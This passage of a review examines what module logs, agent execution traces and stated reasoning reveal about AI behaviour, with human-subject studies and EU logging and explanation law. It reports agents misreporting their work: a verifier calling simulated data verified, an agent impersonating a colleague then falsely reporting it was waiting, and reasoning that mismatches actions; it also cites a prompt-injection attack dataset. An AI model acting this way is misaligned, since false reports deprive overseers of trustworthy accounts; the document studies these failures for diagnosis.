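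The crudest swap is a random choice, as in the Switching Ensemble of Nachum and colleagues. *UniPool* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the router with random selection in each layer of the deeper half of three models, one layer at a time. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by 1.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.2 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.0 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The experiment does not show how a model would do with random selection in every layer at once.

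Swaps can be harmless even when the experts involved produce very different outputs. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) compared the experts that a model chose before and after developers merged it with another model. The outputs of the incoming and outgoing experts were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Yet the combined outputs of the old and new sets had similarities between 0.90 and 0.98. Experts that appear in both sets explain some of that similarity, but random sets with the same overlap scored 0.11 to 0.15 lower. However, similar outputs from one layer do not guarantee the same final answer.

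The effect of replacing an expert also depends on how highly the router ranked it. *HDA-MoE*, a 2026 paper on scheduling experts in hardware, replaced chosen experts with ones that had narrowly missed selection. It reports an average similarity of 0.949 between the old and new outputs when the replaced expert was not the router's first choice. Replacing the first choice changed the output more.

### Forcing experts to run

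If redundancy hides the effect of removing an expert, switching that expert on where it would not normally run may still reveal what it can do. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) raised the router's scores for chosen experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one in each of many layers. In one test, they sent a colon that introduces a data type in Python code to the experts that usually handle the colon in clock times. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%. When they forced random experts instead, the share was 2%.

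Forcing experts to run changed the subject of the model's text less than its format. The researchers identified the experts most often used for Chinese words about religion and forced them to run on 60 neutral English prompts. This made English religious words about seven times as probable as forcing random experts did, so the effect was not just repetition of the Chinese words used to choose the experts. But the probability was still below 1%, and the model's text hardly changed. One likely reason that format changed more is that each digit makes another digit more likely. Forcing the clock-time experts for only the first four tokens was enough to raise the share of digits to 60%.

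The effect also depended on how much weight the experts received. Forcing gave them a routing weight of about 0.96, whereas a first-choice expert normally gets about 0.42. At a weight of 0.42, the experts for religion still raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times its normal level. At 0.125, an equal share for each of the eight experts, the effect disappeared. If a log omits the weights, two entries can therefore list the same expert even though it had much more influence in one case than in the other.

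Forcing the model to use particular experts shows that they can produce an effect, but not that the model depends on them when the router selects them unaided. To test this, Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert that the router had selected at a single layer and compared the result with removing another active expert. For religion, the difference was 0.26 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. For clock times, the model gave its answer a probability of 99.98% before the removal, so there was almost no room to measure a drop. They consider the test inconclusive because the model may compensate for one missing expert, and they propose removing the whole sequence of experts next.

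## Language-model agents: logs of tool calls and sub-agents

A language-model agent's modules are tools, such as a search engine or a payment function, and sometimes sub-agents, which are other language models with their own tasks. The main language model is the selector. It writes which tool to call and with what arguments, a surrounding program called the harness runs the tool, and the model reads the result before its next step.

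The harness can save all of this as an execution trace, the ordered record of messages, tool calls, arguments and results. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes several groups who need such records. Developers use them to reconstruct errors, and operators use them to watch for risks. Auditors want to see which permissions and policies applied, and customers want to know what the agent did and what they can still change. In some cases the law also requires logs.

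### The model decides and the tool carries out

A tool usually does what its label describes, because a programmer wrote it as ordinary code. If a function called `issue_refund` ran with the amount £48 and reported success, £48 has almost certainly left the shop's account. The trace therefore gives a good answer to the second of the three questions, what the module does, which was hard to answer for options and experts.

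A log of tool calls is a poor explanation of why the selector chose a particular module. The language model made that decision and the tool only carried it out, so the log records what the agent did but not why. In MYCIN, by contrast, the logged rule was itself a step in the reasoning.

Sub-agents are harder to interpret than tools because they make decisions, and a label such as "verifier" names a role that the sub-agent may not perform. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the language model Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Faulty verification occurred in 44 runs, but the original error could be an invented fact, a bad decision, a misread result or a task garbled before it reached the team. A log entry of "verifier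 active" would not distinguish between these cases.

### A wrong refund

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle complaints. On 20 March, an upset customer writes that her kettle has stopped working and asks for her money back. The shop refunds faulty goods within 30 days of delivery and offers a repair after that. This is the trace:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | Message from the customer |
| 2 | `get_order` returns: kettle, £48, delivered 2 February |
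| 3 | `search_policy` returns: refund within 30 days of delivery, repair afterwards |
| 4 | `issue_refund` with the amount £48 returns: paid |
| 5 | Message to the customer: the refund is on its way |

The kettle had arrived 46 days earlier, so the agent should have offered a repair. The manager who discovers the mistake can get some answers from the trace:

| Question | Does the trace answer it? |
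|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Yes, it paid £48 at step 4 |
| Did the payment tool work? | Yes, it paid the amount the agent entered |
| Did the agent have the facts it needed? | Yes, from steps 2 and 3 |
| Why did it pay? | No |
| Would it have paid a calmer customer? | No, someone has to run the case again |
| Could it pay without anyone's approval? | Only if the harness also logs permissions |
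| Who can correct the mistake, and how? | No |

The same five entries would appear whether the agent miscounted the days, counted them from when the kettle broke, or gave in because the customer was upset. A date calculator would fix the first problem and a clearer policy might fix the second, but neither would fix the third.

The report's third standard question is whether another choice would have changed the outcome. If the agent had called `offer_repair` at step 4, no money would have moved at that step, which makes the question look easier here than it was for experts. But the customer might have objected and the agent might then have paid at step 6, just as the delivery robot could still swerve a tenth of a second after engineers overrode its selector.

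### Checking what an agent did

Traces are most useful for checking what an agent says it did against what it actually did. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who read only those reports would have blamed a slow colleague, but the trace shows the renamed account and the wrong recipient.

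Such checks require the arguments passed to the tools as well as the tools' names. Some agents in the study passed a placeholder to a tool, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real key, and the tool reported success. A log of only the tool's name and status would not have shown the problem.

In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41 they received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. Someone reading the trace in time could therefore catch many errors without knowing the agent's reasons. For the refund, a few lines of code comparing the delivery date with the policy would be enough to catch the error. These counts depend on Claude's annotations, which nobody had yet checked against a second set made by humans.

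### Explanations built from traces

A trace can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than most users would read. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns traces into structured reports and short explanations. The system first splits the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, a language model assesses whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled, and whether anything in the trace supports that. Ordinary code then discards any assessment that doesn't point to an entry in the trace.

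The code then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence. If the agent treats a requirement as settled without support, the report labels it "ungrounded". If a tool result has settled the requirement but the agent still treats it as open, the label is "missed external evidence". A language model then puts the report into prose, using only what the report contains.

The researchers ran the system on 548 traces from agents that answered questions with the help of tools. For 32 traces, human annotators independently filled in the same kind of report. On average, the system's reports matched 81.6% of the requirements in the human reports, compared with 6.1% when the same language model wrote the whole report in one go. A single wrong detail made a whole requirement count as an error, so the reports written in one go may be more useful than 6.1% suggests. The system's score fell to 64.4%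 for an agent whose published traces contained no explicit tool calls.

Human annotators also rated explanations that the model wrote straight from the raw trace. They considered 73% complete enough but rejected 46% outright as unfaithful to the trace. The explanations were often plausible but inaccurate. An AI judge was much more lenient. Among 23 explanations rated by both, it approved the overall quality of 83%, while the humans approved 22%.

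An explanation can be true to the trace without being faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the trace does not show how the model reached its decisions. If the 30-day limit were one of the requirements in the refund case, the system could report that the agent treated it as met without support. That report would be correct and useful to the manager, but it wouldn't explain why the agent paid. Vineis and colleagues stress that their system can explain only what the trace recorded.

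Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, looked for patterns across many runs instead. GPT-5 read each trace without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of problem. In 50 airline customer-service tasks, the clearest sign of failure was losing track of the task's state, such as the details of a booking. This flag appeared in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with the flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

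The abstract describes this as a 49% reduction in the probability of success, which sounds causal, but the study only observed the runs. Complicated bookings might cause agents both to lose track and to fail. The sample is also small, with 16 flagged runs. The percentages imply 19 failures, but the paper's results table lists 22. Invalid tool calls were more common in successful runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%), perhaps because agents that attempted more also made more recoverable mistakes.

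In 33 web tasks, GPT-5 flagged a wrong choice of tool in 48.4% of failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues call such mistakes decisive, but if wrong choices were unrelated to success, two runs would both be free of them about 27% of the time.

### Naming the agent and the step

When a team of agents fails, developers want to know which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. The standard test is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 2025. People labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the paper that introduced Who&When, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step.

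Accuracy has since improved. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, a search agent retrieved a table of films, but a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in the table, so the final answer was five films instead of six. The method correctly identified the second agent's step as the source of the error.

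With the language model GLM-5.2, the method identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 52.7%. When the same model read the whole trace and answered directly, it scored 62.5% and 17.9%. But both approaches usually came within three steps of the labelled step, the method in 71.7% of runs and direct reading in 68.5%.

Scores are higher on a newer collection, *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Each run repeats the first part of a successful run exactly and then has an error injected, so the step where the failure began is known. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 80.3%, compared with 69.7% for simple reading. Much of the difference between the two collections therefore comes from the runs and their labels rather than from the method. An injected error may also be easier to spot than one the agent made itself.

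The method identified the kind of error in only 41.0% of those 300 runs, less often than it found the step. *VERSE* (2026), by contrast, used 1,354 traces with one injected fault each and found the kind of fault much easier to identify than its location. One reason is that some faults removed something from the trace, such as a file edit, and the AI reader then placed the fault at the message just after the gap.

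An error in the trace also may not be the cause of a failure. In another *VERSE* experiment, injecting two faults into previously successful runs made 81.0% of them fail, but the rest still succeeded.

Which step counts as "decisive" depends on the definition. If the refund agent had written "eligible for refund" in its notes before it paid, Wang and colleagues would choose the note, because they look for the earliest error that led to the failure. *AgentRx* (2026), a collection of 170 failed runs that includes retail customer service, labels the first failure from which the agent could not recover, which would probably be the payment. Wang and colleagues compared their choice with the human label in 88 Who&When runs, and their step was the same in 40, earlier in 37 and later in 11.

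Sometimes no agent is responsible for a failure. Wang and colleagues noticed that several runs in Who&When ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a call from the orchestrator, the agent that directed the others. A text search of the raw traces found this crash in 26 of the 58 runs from hand-built systems. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. For 21 of these, the benchmark's labels list an agent other than the orchestrator as the cause, so a method that correctly identified the crash would be marked wrong.

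*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also warns that the cause of a failure sometimes lies outside the agent. It recommends changing the agent, the harness or the environment in a controlled way to see whether the failure depends on it. It accepts automated labels for sorting minor failures, but calls for a named person to make the decision when a label would assign responsibility within an organisation.

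### Replaying a run with one change

The methods that Deng and colleagues compared only read the trace, but the definition of a decisive step is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly. The central argument of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) is that reading a trace cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it.

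They give an example from a collection of attacks on agents. In 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where an attack worked, the malicious content had reached the agent in a response from an online service rather than through local files. This count mostly reflects how the collection was built, so it is weak evidence that online services are especially dangerous. Of the tasks they could classify, 84.6% were set up to deliver the content that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it targeted, the odds ratio was 1.15, where 1 means no difference, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

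Pakhomov and Nijkamp instead propose saving the system's state mid-run, changing one thing in the history that the agent sees, and letting the run continue. Researchers can repair an earlier error, insert a new one, replace the history with neutral text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. In one experiment Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared among their own thoughts.

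In the refund case, an engineer could rerun the agent from just before step 4, replacing the customer's message with a calmer one. Because a language model's output varies between runs, the engineer would need to run each version many times. If the agent paid in 18 of 20 runs with the original message and 3 of 20 with the calmer one, the tone clearly affected the decision. The trace makes this test possible by recording what the agent had seen, but the engineer also needs a copy of the order database and a payment system that moves no real money.

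It is easy to restore a state incorrectly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and had a fixed program, rather than a language model, continue from each one. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

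The final score was the same in every case, so an engineer who checked only the score would have missed the differences. Nobody has measured whether such differences change what a language model does. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers, so engineers would have to compare averages over repeated runs.

Tests that restore a saved state and continue with the same agent are rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found one paper that ran such a test, and the other found three.

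### Authority and permission

Even a complete record of tool calls may leave out whether the agent was entitled to make them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, of which 46 were research papers, and recorded what each one clearly described:

| Clearly described | Documents (of 63) |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 |
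| Limits of the agent's authority | 17 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 |
| A validator independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 |

Many other documents mentioned these safeguards without enough detail, including 40 that mentioned checks before an action. One person did most of the coding, and the documents were not a representative sample, so the counts do not show how many deployed systems lack safeguards. They do show that outsiders can learn much more about what agents do than about who allowed it.

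In the refund case, the trace records the payment but not whether the shop had authorised the agent to pay £48 without approval, or whether the person who wrote in was entitled to act for the account holder. The policy text at step 3 has no version number, so an auditor reading the trace a year later might compare the payment with the wrong rules.

These gaps affect the explanation as well as the blame. If the harness had blocked refunds more than 30 days after delivery, the agent could not have paid, whatever its reasons. The missing check therefore helps explain the payment, but it leaves no entry in the log.

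*Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit log that covers the whole chain from reasoning to action, together with enforced rules on what the agent may do, which tools it may use and when it needs approval. Shi and DiFranzo warn that logging everything could expose customers' private data and put employees under surveillance. They suggest giving each group only the part of the record it needs, with the parts linked by a shared identifier for the action. The customer could then ask about her refund without seeing the shop's internal records.

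### Adding the model's stated reasoning

Many agents write out reasoning before they call a tool, and a harness can log that too. Before step 4, the refund agent might have written, "The kettle is faulty and the order is within the refund period, so I will refund £48." This would help the manager because it points to a mistake about dates and contains a claim she can check.

But the same model generated the sentence, and it may have paid for a different reason. Chaduvula and colleagues call such reasoning necessary but insufficient, because it is self-reported and can differ from what drove the agent's behaviour. They recommend comparing each stated intention with the tool call that followed.

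Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between reasoning and action in 43 of their 95 failed runs. This is not an estimate of how often stated reasoning is unfaithful, because the study covered only failures and successful runs may have fewer mismatches. The count would also leave out any false reason that fits the action, such as the sentence about the refund period if the agent actually paid because the customer was upset.

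A model's answers can also depend little on its written reasoning. Hou and colleagues found that the vision model CodeV's answers rarely changed when random crops altered its written reasoning. But if models rarely correct a false claim once it appears in their own reasoning, a mistake there can still affect later steps.

Logging the reasoning can even make a bad decision look better supported. The system of Vineis and colleagues counts an agent's own reflections as internal evidence and tool results as external evidence. Without the sentence about the refund period, the system would label the 30-day requirement "ungrounded". With it, the label could become "self grounded", which belongs to the group where behaviour and evidence agree, although the claim is false. To interpret that label correctly, a manager would have to know that the agent's own reflections were the only evidence.

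Engineers can test the stated reason like any other part of the history. They could replace it with "The kettle arrived 46 days ago, so the order is outside the refund period" and let the agent continue. If the agent then offers a repair, its belief about the dates probably mattered. If it still pays the refund, something else was enough to produce that decision, and the engineers could try the calmer message next.

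## Experiments on people: whether naming the module helps them predict

The manager who reads the refund trace may feel that she understands the agent. Someone could test this by asking her to predict what it will do with the next late complaint. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people's sense of understanding is often unrelated to whether an explanation is accurate. A module log gives false assurance if it makes people feel they understand a system better without improving their predictions of it.

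### Clearer steps, but no better predictions

In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) measured both outcomes for networks that answer questions about computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. Researchers had often called neural module networks interpretable, but Hu and colleagues knew of no one who had tested this with people.

Two of the networks had named modules, such as `Find` and `Compare`. One learned to choose modules by imitating sequences from experts, and the other learned its own sequences while being trained to answer. A third network, MAC, had no modules. All three worked in steps, weighting the words of the question and regions of the picture at each step.

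Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw these weights for every step, and the name of the chosen module if there was one. They rated how clear the steps were in 200 examples from each network. In another test, they saw 100 examples that the network had answered correctly and 100 that it had answered incorrectly. The answer was hidden, and they had to say whether the network had succeeded, so guessing would be right half the time.

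| Network | Clarity (1 to 4) | Outcomes people predicted correctly | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, expert sequences | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Modules, own sequences | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC, no modules | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

The network with expert sequences fits the definition of false assurance. People rated its steps a full point clearer than MAC's, but they predicted its failures no better than MAC's, and not reliably better than by guessing. Hu and colleagues suspect that it learned to produce the sequences people expect while solving the problem in some other way, which would make its steps plausible but not faithful.

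People predicted clearly better than chance only with the network that had learned its own module sequences. Hu and colleagues conclude that this network is easier to understand than MAC on both measures, but the evidence on prediction is weak, because its lead over MAC is 6 percentage points with a 95% interval from about −4 to 16. The modular networks may also have received higher ratings for a reason unrelated to names, since MAC ran for 12 steps, more than the others needed on average, which gave people more to follow.

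People can also predict failure without knowing what any module does. If the highlighted regions look scattered when a network is about to fail, people can learn to expect failure when they see scattered regions. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation when it is wrong, would let people predict its errors in the same way.

A score of 62.5% would also be less useful in practice than it sounds, because the network fails on only 7% of questions. Suppose someone reviews 1,000 of its answers and correctly judges 62.5% of the right ones and 62.5% of the wrong ones. They would flag 44 of the 70 wrong answers as wrong, but also 349 of the 930 right ones, so only about one in nine flagged answers would be wrong.

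### Explaining a robot's part in a conversation

In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a robot that joins group conversations. When the robot speaks, a neural network decides whether to address one person or everyone, and whether to ask a question, give an answer or make another kind of remark. A "flat" version picks one of ten combinations in a single step. A hierarchical version makes a series of labelled choices, such as whether to start a topic or respond to one. A record of those choices would look much like a module log.

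People in the study read a short text instead of that record. Nigro and colleagues fitted decision trees to imitate the network, and the language model GPT-5.4 turned the path through the trees into the text. Hierarchical and flat explanations both had one heading for whom the robot addressed and one for what it said, but the hierarchical ones drew on a separate tree for each choice and the flat ones on a single tree.

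Twenty people recruited online each watched 14 clips of the robot talking with two others. They rated the explanations that came with six of the clips. Four more clips stopped just before the robot spoke. For these, they read an explanation of what it was about to do, with the decision blanked out, and tried to fill in the blanks. For the remaining four, they predicted the robot's behaviour without an explanation, then saw one explanation of each kind and chose the better match.

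Nigro and colleagues had four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| People rate hierarchical explanations more highly than flat ones | Not supported: 3.59 against 3.34 on a standard satisfaction scale, not a significant difference |
| People prefer hierarchical explanations in a direct comparison | Supported: 45 choices against 23, with 7 for both and 5 for neither (p = 0.014) |
| People predict the robot better with hierarchical explanations than with flat ones | Not supported: no significant difference |
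| People predict the robot better with an explanation than without one | Not supported: no significant difference |

The ratings do not establish the abstract's claim that people found the hierarchical explanations more helpful. The preference is clear, but it came without any measurable gain in prediction. People predicted no better even after reading the reasons for the decision they were trying to guess. Nigro and colleagues suggest that this is because several remarks are often reasonable at the same moment. That seems likely, since their best network's first choice matched the robot's recorded behaviour only 64% of the time in a dataset of similar conversations.

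The study was too small to rule out a benefit. Each person made two predictions with each kind of explanation, for a total of 40 per kind. If people were right about half the time, chance could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points between the two kinds. The comparison with no explanation used different clips, which may have been harder or easier. No one rated their understanding without an explanation, so the study cannot show whether the explanations gave people false confidence.

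An example in the paper shows why preference is a weak test. One flat explanation includes the claim that the conversation had gone on for a while "without becoming repetitive". None of the network's inputs measures repetition, and the tree had checked only things like the length of an earlier remark. GPT-5.4 apparently added the reason itself, and someone watching the clip could not tell.

### Brain areas as explanations

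Psychologists have studied a similar problem using statements about parts of the brain. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some people saw versions that also attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge", which added nothing to either explanation.

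*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. All three groups in the study (81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts) rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students but not to the experts, and it made good explanations less satisfying to the experts.

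*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) points out two flaws in the original design. The added neuroscience made the explanations longer, and it changed the sentence structure in a way that could hide the circularity of the bad ones. The paper's four experiments, which tested 385 students, moved the neuroscience to a separate sentence at the end. The neuroscience still raised ratings of both good and bad explanations, and it raised them more than irrelevant social science or "hard" science did. Skill in analytical thinking did not reduce the effect.

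In ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, adding pictures of brains to an article's text did little to make it more credible (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013, *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*). The experiments repeated an earlier study, which had found that such pictures made an article more credible.

Väth and colleagues ran their own version online with 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. Which finding was being explained affected ratings about as much as the explanation's quality did, so a study that uses only a few examples could easily mislead. In a separate classroom experiment, 887 students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding the neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28.

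Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found the effect to be mild but highly significant among laypeople. It was stronger for people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than for mock jurors' verdicts.

### How far the parallel goes

"The robot swerved because obstacle avoidance was active" is much like the statement about the frontal lobe. Both name a part and its supposed function, but neither describes how the part produced the effect. A reader who finds one satisfying may well find the other satisfying for the same reason.

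But Weisberg and colleagues chose statements that were irrelevant to the explanation, whereas a log line can be useful, for example to a technician looking for the right code to open. The appeal may also be specific to neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that it comes from a common belief that the brain is the best explanation for anything mental, and people may not believe the same of software modules. These experiments measured how people judged explanations, not whether they could predict anything from them.

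In a closer parallel, *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested the effect of adding only a name to an explanation. In one story, Randy takes a valuable painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly tells him to. Some people read that he did it because he tends to imitate others and obey commands. Others read that he did it because he has "Depathapy, a tendency to" do the same things. The researchers had invented the word, but people found explanations that included it more satisfying.

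A further experiment suggested that this happens because a name leads people to infer an underlying cause. For a software module, that inference is partly correct, because the name "obstacle avoidance" refers to actual code. But readers may also assume that the code does one coherent job, and some modules don't. The gpt-oss-20b expert, for example, handles both bruises and resistors.

Some names probably reassure people more than others. Hemmatian and Sloman found in *Explaining without Information* that people rated explanations as less comprehensive and less natural if their community did not commonly use the label. If this applies to module logs, "obstacle avoidance active" will seem to explain more than "option 2 active", even if the two modules are identical.

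### Measures that would detect false assurance

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on people's own ratings of explanations. Such ratings can depend on who answers and how the question is worded, and they reveal opinions rather than whether an explanation is useful. Gyevnar and Towers recommend adding tasks with answers that researchers can check. Here are four of them, with examples for the delivery robot:

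| What people predict | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | Will it turn left, turn right or go straight on? | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about long runs |
| The overall goal | Did its training reward speed or a smooth ride? | Researchers have to train several agents with different goals |
| The next sub-goal | What will it try to do over the next few seconds? | Nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal |
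| What would change its action | Would it still swerve if the bin were gone? | Finding the smallest sufficient change takes a lot of computing |

A module log can spoil some of these tasks by giving away the answer. For example, "swerve left active" reveals the next action. When asked for the sub-goal, people could copy the label, so their score would measure the label's accuracy rather than their understanding. Researchers can avoid both problems by showing people the log of earlier runs, then asking about new situations without showing the log.

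The last task in the table is the most useful for testing a module log, particularly if researchers also ask what would happen with another module in control. Any module would have swerved at the planter, but someone who takes "obstacle avoidance active" as the reason will probably say that route following would have gone straight. Engineers can check the answer in a simulator.

To isolate the effect of naming modules, researchers could show everyone the same robot and randomly assign each person to see no log, a log with module numbers, a log with module labels, or a labelled log from an unrelated run. If the unrelated log satisfied people as much as the correct one, their satisfaction would have little to do with the log's content. Adebayo and colleagues used the same logic to test saliency maps.

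Each person would make predictions and state how confident they were. Suppose people without a log are 60% confident on average and right 58% of the time, while those with the labelled log are 80% confident and right 60% of the time. The log has raised confidence by 20 percentage points and accuracy by 2. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest recording how long people take to answer, though this measure is noisy. Faster answers that are no more accurate could mean that the log saved people effort, or that it made them less careful.

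If the robot goes straight in 90% of the test situations, people can score 90% by always predicting that. Researchers therefore need to include plenty of situations where it swerves, much as Hu and colleagues used equal numbers of successes and failures.

They also need many more predictions than the existing studies collected. A study needs about 1,560 independent predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55%. Hu and colleagues had 200 for each network.

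The most direct measure for people who supervise agents is how well they supervise them. A shop could give some managers the traces of proposed refunds and give others only the agent's requests, then count how many wrong refunds each group blocks. It would also have to count the correct refunds each group blocks, because the trace might only make managers more suspicious, and a manager who refused every refund would block all the wrong ones.

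## European law: the duty to log and the right to an explanation

European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, and treats that right separately from the duty to keep logs. Without such a right, a customer who wants to know why a shop's agent turned her down depends on the shop's goodwill, whereas the shop's manager can ask the engineers for the agent's trace.

Many of the requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness or sorting job applications, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, because Annex III does not mention refunds. An agent that decides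 which customers may buy a phone in instalments probably would count, because it assesses their credit.

### Recording, interpreting and explaining

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result.

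Even that list does not include which part of the system acted. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) found that none of the purposes Article 12 sets for logs requires records of individual components. On that reading, a provider could comply without keeping a module log.

Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. Where relevant, the instructions must describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The article does not require the provider to explain anything to a person whose application the deployer refuses.

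Article 86 entitles that person to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the deployer relied on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can create exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

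The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, often provides a right to an explanation. This right covers decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The organisation responsible for the data, called the controller, must give that person "meaningful information about the logic involved" on request.

| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
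|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | No named recipient | A system that can log relevant events |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Output the deployer can interpret, with instructions |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | An explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | The person whose data it used | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision |

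### When the duties begin

The GDPR right already applies, but the AI Act's logging duty does not yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12 and 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

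It is less clear whether customers can rely on Article 86 yet. It belongs to a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so under the amended Article 113 it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III uses as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A customer whom the phone company refuses today could argue that Annex III already lists this kind of system, and the company could reply that no such system is legally high-risk yet. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2027 for the Annex III rules and does not mention Article 86.

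If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption seems to be worded broadly enough to include Article 86, so a phone company that keeps using an unchanged 2026 system might not owe its customers an explanation under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

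### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered what the GDPR requires an explanation to contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it had told CK enough and that trade secrecy protected the rest. It had told her her score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had made its prediction. When CK tried to have the ruling enforced, the city of Vienna refused on the ground that the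 agency had already complied, although it had told her nothing more.

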